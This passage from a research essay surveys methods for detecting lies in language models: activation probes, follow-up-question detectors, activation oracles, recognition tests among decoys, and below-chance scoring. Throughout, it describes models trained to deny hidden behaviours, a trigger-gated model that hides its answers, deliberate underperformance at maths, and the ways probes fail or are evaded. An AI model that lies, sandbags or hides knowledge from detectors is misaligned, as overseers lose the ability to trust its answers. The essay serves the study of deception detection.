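| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The direction worked on Llama and Mistral and narrowly beat the limit on Qwen. It failed on Gemma, but that test included only 34 lies. In at least two models, therefore, activations differ between true and false denials even when the words are the same.

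We can't conclude that the difference comes from knowledge, because the lies and the honest denials answered different questions. The questions used to build the direction also differed in more than whether the model knew the answers. A classifier using only their text could tell the two groups apart 95% of the time. On the full Llama dataset, the direction scored 0.865, but removing the part of it that responded to the wording of denials lowered the score to 0.349.

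The direction did worse on models trained to deny knowing the user's gender. It scored 0.861 on Llama, against a limit of 0.824, but only 0.440 on Mistral.

If the direction does track knowledge, the results don't show whether the model had retrieved the answer. The questions included the correct option, so the model might have recognised it and then denied knowing it, in which case the probe detected retrieved knowledge. Alternatively, the model might have represented only that it could answer questions on that subject. The probe would then have detected a sign of stored knowledge that the model had not retrieved.

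### Instructions and intentions to deceive

A model may also represent that it is supposed to deceive someone, which could help a detector catch a lie even if the model never retrieves the truth. Pacchiardi and colleagues found early evidence of such a signal, although their detector uses a model's answers rather than its activations. After a suspected lie, they ask the model 48 yes/no questions unrelated to the lie, such as "Is it ever wrong to lie?" A classifier then estimates from the answers whether the model lied.

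The detector's score correlated with how likely the model was to lie in later replies, at between 0.84 and 0.96. It gave false alarms when a prompt told the model to lie but the model had not yet said anything false. It missed earlier lies when a new instruction told the model to be truthful for the rest of the conversation. When the researchers replaced an honest model's correct answers with wrong ones, the detector still gave a low probability of lying.

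These results suggest that the detector responds to a disposition to lie rather than to false statements as such. It would therefore help catch the Boardwalk reply if a user had told the model to mislead quiz contestants, whether or not the model retrieved "Oasis". It would not flag an innocent retrieval failure, which involves no such disposition and is not a lie. The difficult case is a model that gives a false answer because of a role or a trained habit, without representing any aim to deceive.

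Some activation probes also seem to learn to detect which instruction the model received. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained one of their probes on true scientific statements, which the model repeated after an instruction to be honest or dishonest. Both groups contained the same statements, so the probe could succeed by telling one instruction from the other.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They had models play characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and also collected the models' answers in their ordinary role as an assistant. They counted a reply as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an assistant, even if it fitted the character's beliefs. That is broader than most definitions of lying, but it shows whether a probe can detect a fact that the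 role rejects.

In one test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could do well just by detecting the character prompt. In a second test, the researchers placed both the true and the false answers after the character prompt. In a third, the correct answer broke an instruction and the wrong one obeyed it. For example, the model had to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe scored "(13)" and "[11]". The table shows some probes' AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B.

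| Probe | Answers after their own prompts | Both answers after the character prompt | Correct answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, true statements | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

An AUROC well below 0.5 means the probe ranked the answers backwards. In the last test, the older probes in the table tended to score the correct answer as the lie because it went against the instruction. Some probes also tracked how likely the model was to produce an answer, which usually correlates with whether the answer is true.

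Von Klinski and colleagues' probe avoids these problems because its training examples include correct answers that break an instruction. Its success in the second test suggests that a model's activations can still differ between true and false answers while the model is playing a character who believes the false ones.

However, these were easy facts, and the yes/no questions stated the claim being tested, as in "Does the Earth travel around the Sun once each year?" A question about which band first played at the Boardwalk doesn't mention the answer, Oasis. The probe also reads the activations at the end of the answer, so the model might register that an answer is false only after writing it. The truth may then not have influenced which answer the model chose.

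### Detectors tested on trained liars

Detectors do much worse when the model lies because of training rather than a prompt. Cooney and colleagues tested a version of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe, a version of Pacchiardi and colleagues' method that uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no", and a new probe called Did-You-Lie.

The Did-You-Lie probe reads a model's activations at the token where it answers "yes" or "no" to a follow-up question about whether it lied in its last message. To train the probe, the researchers told models to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. They then asked the models which country a famous city is in, followed by the question about lying. The follow-up question gives the model another chance to retrieve the truth, so the argument about identical activations during the original reply doesn't show that the probe must fail.

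The table compares the median results on prompted lies with those on the model organisms that Cooney and colleagues trained to deny a hidden behaviour, such as giving wrong answers to maths questions in English.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
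| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The thresholds account for part of the drop in balanced accuracy. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe still ranked trained lies above honest replies 75% of the time, but at its threshold it did barely better than chance.

One comparison suggests that unretrieved knowledge may explain some of the detectors' failures, but not all of them. Cooney and colleagues gave an untrained model a system prompt that stated the user's gender and told the model to deny knowing it. The Did-You-Lie probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on these denials, so it could detect this kind of lie when the fact was in the prompt. It did worse when training had put the same belief into the weights. The other two detectors were near chance even with the prompt, so for them the kind of lie seems to have been the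 problem.

But the trained models had retrieved the hidden belief, since they wrote it out in their reasoning before denying it. The belief may not have been active at the tokens that a probe read. Some chat formats also delete earlier reasoning when the user asks a new question, so the model would have to retrieve the belief again before answering. Even so, unretrieved knowledge is not the obvious explanation for these failures.

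Later results make it even less likely. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, in which most of the lies contradicted something stated earlier in the conversation. Their best design reads six layers and every token of the last question and reply. On seven of Cooney and colleagues' model organisms, it had a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for Did-You-Lie. The questions and some of the models differed between the studies, so the comparison is only approximate. But even a simple probe on the best single layer reached 0.86. The activations evidently contained information about these lies that earlier detectors had not used.

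The new probes are still far from reliable. On a version of the test with the reasoning removed and a follow-up question added, probes of the same design had a median AUROC of 0.91 across eight model organisms. At a threshold that flagged 2% of honest denials, they caught a median of 40% of the lies.

The probe did worst on the model trained to underperform at maths, with an AUROC of 0.63. When the researchers added an earlier exchange in which the model answered a maths question wrongly, the AUROC rose to 0.93. We would expect this if the example activated the model's knowledge of its own behaviour. But the example also put evidence of that behaviour into the conversation, which may have helped the probe in other ways. With the reasoning left in and no follow-up question, the AUROC was still only 0.70, even though that reasoning stated the hidden behaviour. Hollinsworth and colleagues offer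 another partial explanation, which is that the probe may have been confused because this model tended to write that it was "trained to" underperform rather than simply that it did.

The researchers also tested models developed in China on politically sensitive questions. Every probe distinguished false answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. This suggests that training a model to censor a subject doesn't necessarily make the truth undetectable. However, the true and false answers were different texts, so the probes might have relied partly on how official claims are worded. The researchers also left out answers that were neither clearly truthful nor clearly false.

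Cooney et al. and Hollinsworth et al. both kept only the trained lies whose reasoning revealed the hidden behaviour, so neither study measured how well detectors work when a model lies without retrieving the truth.

### Translating activations into text

Some newer tools describe a model's activations in words. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations without seeing the text that produced them. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave one the activations from their model organisms' denials and asked, "Did the assistant respond truthfully?"

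The oracle's median AUROC was 0.94, slightly above their probe's 0.91. It did much better than the probe on the models that hid the user's gender, but like the probe it did worst on the maths model, with an AUROC of 0.80. It also read far more activations and needed far more compute. Reading the activations was not much better on these lies than a simple test with a median AUROC of 0.91, which asked each model whether it had been truthful and measured how strongly it leaned towards admitting a lie.

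The argument about identical activations applies to oracles too. If a stored fact makes no difference to the activations, the oracle receives the same input whether or not the model has stored it. An oracle may also have its own knowledge, since developers can build it from the same language model it examines. If the activations showed that the model had named the Stone Roses, the oracle might itself retrieve the fact about Oasis and report that the answer was false. That report would be correct, but it would not show that the model had retrieved the fact.

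Anthropic has developed a related tool, the natural language autoencoder, by training Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text. The company says such techniques make it easier to detect unsafe behaviour or dishonest reasoning.

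## Testing for knowledge the model did not retrieve

A detector that reads only the original reply can miss a fact that the model stores but did not retrieve. An examiner can check for the fact by prompting the model again. Forensic psychologists have long used this kind of test on people.

### Recognising the answer among decoys

Examiners use the Concealed Information Test to look for signs that a suspect recognises a detail of the crime. They might ask whether the thief took a gold watch, a diamond ring or a pearl necklace, while sensors measure how much the suspect sweats in response to each item. An innocent suspect would react most to the right item only by luck. With six questions and five options each, the chance of this happening every time is 1 in 15,625.

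*Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* (Ben-Shakhar, 2012) describes the 1959 experiment by David Lykken that drew researchers' attention to the test. Some participants committed a mock crime and others did not. The test identified 88% of the guilty participants and wrongly flagged none of the innocent ones. In two later studies of real Israeli police cases, it wrongly flagged 2% and 5% of innocent suspects but missed 42% and 20% of guilty ones. The police had asked each suspect roughly two questions, far fewer than researchers recommend.

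Innocent people can also recognise details they have read in a newspaper. Ben-Shakhar therefore stresses that the test detects knowledge, and that investigators need further evidence to infer deception.

Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapted the test to language models by measuring activations instead of sweat. The model reads a multiple-choice question, and the method records its activations at the last token of each option. To learn what recognition looks like, Dingeto first uses N questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. The item-contrast direction is

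w = (1/N) × Σ (activations at the right option − average activations at the wrong options),

where the sum runs over those questions. Each option j in a new question then gets the score

rⱼ = xⱼ · w,

where xⱼ stands for the activations at that option. The method takes the highest-scoring option to be the one that the model recognises as correct. Suppose there were only two activations and w was (2, 1). If the activations were (3, 1) at "Oasis" and (1, 2) at "the Stone Roses", the scores would be 7 and 4, so the method would pick Oasis.

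Dingeto told eight models from five families to contradict what they knew in their answers. The method picked out the right answer with an accuracy of 0.70–0.87 (chance is 0.25). On questions the models could not answer, its accuracy was 0.28–0.40. It also worked on a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B that Dingeto had trained to hide its answers unless a trigger appeared. Its accuracy there was 0.85 when the model knew the answer and 0.30 when it did not.

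The results were different after unlearning, which is training meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model. Accuracy on Gemma fell from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for questions it had never been able to answer. A low score does not prove that the weights no longer store the fact, because a little further training can sometimes bring back unlearned knowledge. The method also cannot distinguish a fact the model has lost from one it never learned.

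Dingeto also tested whether the model uses the signal that the method reads. Adding the item-contrast direction to the activations at a wrong option made Gemma choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions, so the signal has some influence on the model's answers. The method is not reliable on models that developers have trained to evade it.

An open question has no list of options, so Dingeto builds one from the answers the model gives over repeated attempts. On a model trained to hide its answers to trivia questions, this version had an accuracy of 0.74, but a method that used only the text of the answers reached 0.68. Dingeto's version also cannot find an answer that the model never produces, so the examiner would have to supply it.

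### Drawing out facts that a model denies

An examiner can also try to get the model to state the fact. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, did this with two Qwen3 models that censor political subjects. They used 90 questions and more than 1,500 relevant facts collected from an uncensored model and checked with another. They asked each question ten times and counted a fact as revealed if the model stated it more often than contradicted it.

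The smaller model normally revealed 26% of the facts, but revealed 73% after the researchers fine-tuned it on examples of honest replies. The examples were unrelated to the censored subjects, so the model must have already stored the facts. Some of the increase came from facts the model had previously left out, rather than from corrected falsehoods.

Two other methods worked well without changing the weights, though no method removed every falsehood. The first put 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions in the prompt. The second dropped the usual chat format and had the model continue a document in which a "Chinese AI" gives a censored answer and an "Unbiased AI" then gives a better one.

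These methods may improve accuracy without making the model more honest. Casademunt and colleagues found that ordinary chat examples, which don't emphasize truthfulness, also made the answers more accurate. They suggest that filling the prompt with earlier exchanges may weaken the model's tendency to censor. If so, a model that states a fact under these conditions was not necessarily withholding it consciously before.

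When the researchers presented a model's own replies as another model's, it also judged their truthfulness almost as accurately as an uncensored model did. But when they asked the smaller model directly whether its last reply had been inaccurate, it answered yes more often after truthful replies than after untruthful ones.

### Having a fact and using it

The main objection to all these tests is that a new prompt produces new activations. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) makes this objection to experiments that treat a model's later answer as evidence of its earlier internal state.

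Shkolnikov told two models to secretly choose one of ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was identical in every run, so each model was in the same state each time and could not have made different secret choices in different runs. Yet when Shkolnikov then asked which option they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten. When the prompt itself stated the secret choice, the models gave that option a probability of about 99.9%. Models can evidently retain a secret choice, but naming an option later does not show that they had already chosen it.

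Unlike these secret choices, a stored fact was in the weights all along. If a model consistently picks the right answers over well-chosen decoys, it probably had the relevant facts before the test. But the list of options may have activated them. Models can recognise answers they cannot produce, as Calderon and colleagues found with reversed questions. A positive result therefore shows that the model has the fact, but not that the fact was active when it gave the original reply.

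The objection applies when an examiner uses the test to interpret an earlier reply to an open question. It does not apply in the same way to Dingeto's own multiple-choice experiments, where the options were part of the question, so the model recognised the right one shortly before giving a wrong answer.

Suppose a model has said that the Stone Roses played their first gig at the Boardwalk. An examiner now shows it a list of four Manchester bands, including Oasis, and finds that it recognises Oasis as the right answer. This could happen in three different situations:

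- The model had simply failed to retrieve the fact, and the name on the list reminded it. The original reply was an honest error.
- The model was trying to mislead quiz contestants, and had retrieved "Oasis" in order to avoid it. The original reply was a lie, but the recognition test would have given the same result if it had been an error.
- The model was speaking as a Stone Roses fan and went straight to what the fan would say. It recognises Oasis now, although its activations may not have represented the band before.

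The result makes it unlikely that the model never learned the fact, so it weakens one innocent explanation for the false answer. To tell the remaining explanations apart, the examiner needs evidence about how the model chose that answer.

### Scores below chance

Psychologists get such evidence from people who claim to have forgotten a crime. *Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia* (Jelicic, 2018) describes Randy, who said he had no memory of stabbing his girlfriend. Forensic scientists reconstructed the killing, and examiners wrote 25 two-choice questions about it. They dropped five questions after a panel of psychologists found one answer more plausible than the other. Randy got 14 of the remaining 20 wrong.

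Someone who remembers nothing should get about half the answers right. A score well below that suggests the person knows the right answers and is avoiding them. A guesser would get at least 14 of 20 wrong only 5.8% of the time. Jelicic takes this to mean there was less than a 6% chance that Randy's amnesia was genuine, but that probability also depends on how common feigned amnesia is. The court also had other evidence, and did not believe Randy.

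A model that guesses on four-option questions will get about 25% right, and will get three or fewer right out of 40 only about 0.5% of the time. A model that scores this badly is almost certainly using information about the right answers to choose wrong ones. Wrong answers to open questions don't provide this evidence, because a model can name a wrong band without using the fact about Oasis.

Repeating one multiple-choice question 40 times would not solve this problem, because a model that doesn't know the answer may still pick the Stone Roses every time. The examiner needs many different questions, so the result is evidence about how the model answers questions of that kind, and only indirectly about a single reply.

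Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tried this test on three small models, using ten-option questions. When told to underperform, none scored below chance (10%) in any of four subjects. Two mostly ignored the instruction. The third, Llama 3 8B, got more answers wrong, but largely because it favoured options E and F regardless of which option was correct. In physics, this made it more accurate on questions whose answer was E.

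The models gave wrong answers more often when Cacioli told them to pick the least likely answer instead of telling them to underperform. Two of them then scored well below chance, with one getting only 2.4% of economics questions right. So these models could use what they knew to avoid right answers, but the instruction to underperform did not make them do it.

A model can score very low without working out which answer is right, for example by always choosing the most absurd option. The decoys therefore have to be equally plausible to anyone who lacks the fact. Examiners should also shuffle the options, as *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) does, to check whether the model is avoiding an answer or favouring a letter. They should make each band the right answer equally often, so that a model playing a Stone Roses fan does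 not score below chance merely by always naming that band.

However, a model can lie without retrieving the right answer. If it names the Stone Roses because it remembers that they started out elsewhere, it gives an answer it believes is false, even if "Oasis" never becomes active.

A model that scores near chance may still know the facts. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that below-chance scores expose only 40–60% of people who feign memory loss or a sensory problem. Nearly half of the people who feign these problems deliberately mix right and wrong answers.

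The test can detect knowledge that a reading of the activations misses. One of Dingeto's models had learned to hide its recognition of the right option, and the item-contrast method did no better on it than on unknown answers. But the model got only 11% of four-option questions right, when guessing would give about 25%, so it must still have been using the right answers somewhere in its computation.

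### Changing the hearer or the fact

Changing one thing in the prompt and asking again can also help show what shaped a false answer. Shkolnikov varied what the hearer knew. The models played a stock trader who had used inside information, and a manager called Amy asked whether they had received any. The prompt said either that Amy knew nothing about it or that she had already seen the message.

The models leaned more towards a false denial when Amy did not know. The difference was 33 percentage points for Gemma 4 26B and 13 for Qwen 3.6 27B, though it almost disappeared for Qwen when the question was worded negatively. This is good evidence that the opportunity to mislead Amy influenced the answer. But the inside information was in the prompt, so the experiment did not test whether the models would retrieve a fact from their weights in order to conceal it.

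Researchers could also edit the model's weights so that it stored the Stone Roses as the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk, then tell it again to mislead quiz contestants. If the model had been using the stored answer to choose a wrong one, it should stop naming the Stone Roses and might even answer "Oasis". If it had named the Stone Roses out of habit or because a fan would, its answer should stay the same. Editing an unrelated fact in another copy of the model would show whether the editing itself had changed the answer.

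An unchanged answer would not rule out that the model lied, because some liars, like Pepp's boaster, would say the same thing if it were true. For example, a sales chatbot that lies by denying a product's fault would also deny the fault if it believed there was none.

ROME and MEMIT, two popular methods for changing a stored fact, alter weights in one or a few layers. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found that these methods suppress the old fact without erasing it. They used one set of edits to choose a small share of the altered weights. Removing those weights made models prefer the original answer again in about 70–80% of other edits. A model edited in this way might still use the fact about Oasis when choosing a lie.

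A more thorough method is to train the model on many invented documents that treat the new fact as true. *Believe It or Not* (2025) compares this method with directly altering the model's weights, using false facts such as the claim that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F. Models trained on the documents applied the new fact in related tasks, while models with altered weights struggled to.

Researchers could use a tool from *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) to check whether the model had come to treat the new fact as true. The tool measures how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appear in a model's middle layers while it makes a statement. These words appeared much less strongly when a model stated a false fact it had learned from such documents than when it processed a false fact it had not learned. No published study appears to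 have changed a stored fact and then tested whether the model's lie changed with it.

### What each view of lying would require

For each view, the table shows the tests that would together support a charge of lying, assuming the model has made an assertion. If lying also requires an intention to deceive, the examiner would need further evidence, such as an answer that depends on what the hearer already knows. The last column lists experiments that nobody appears to have published.

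| What the liar needs | Tests that would support the charge | Not yet tried |
|---|---|---|
| A stored belief that the statement is false | The model answers ordinary questions about the fact correctly when nothing pushes it to lie, and recognises the answer among decoys | Dingeto's method on facts that a model stores but usually fails to recall |
| A judgement, while speaking, that it is false | Activations from the original reply represent the answer as false by the time the model settles on it, and changing them changes the answer | Making a wrong option look right to a model that is trying to mislead, to see whether it then avoids that option |
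| A disposition to dissent from it | The model rejects its answer when asked to reconsider, without seeing the right one | Varying how long a model reflects on a steered reply |
| A choice of words made in the light of its falsehood | The model scores well below chance on similar questions, and its false answer changes when the stored fact does | Changing the stored fact and repeating the lie |
| No belief that it is true | The model does not endorse its answer when nothing pushes it to | Checking whether a role had temporarily changed what the model believed |

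A model that uses a fact in only one setting may not believe it. So even if lying requires only a stored belief, the examiner needs the model to answer ordinary questions correctly as well as pick the fact out from among decoys.

The objection about new prompts is much weaker if lying requires only a disposition to dissent. Asking the model to reflect is then the right test, because that view concerns what speakers would say on reflection. But the examiner should not show the model the answer, since a speaker who rejects a statement only after a reminder may not have been disposed to reject it before. Casademunt and colleagues' finding that models can classify their own falsehoods is useful evidence if the same model would also reject the statement in the original conversation.

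The judgement view is the hardest to test by prompting again, because no later reply can show what was active earlier. Researchers can examine the original activations directly if they saved them or can reproduce them by running the same text through the same weights. A later test can still help by showing what recognition of "Oasis" looks like in that model.

If a liar can choose the words long before saying them, as Dana did, the examiner may also need to test earlier versions of the model. A sales chatbot that now denies a fault automatically may have retrieved its knowledge of the fault earlier in training. If so, changing the stored fact in the early version should alter that version's denials or the training that followed from them, but changing it in the finished chatbot might have no effect. Developers often save copies of a model during training, so they could run this comparison,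 but nobody appears to have done so.
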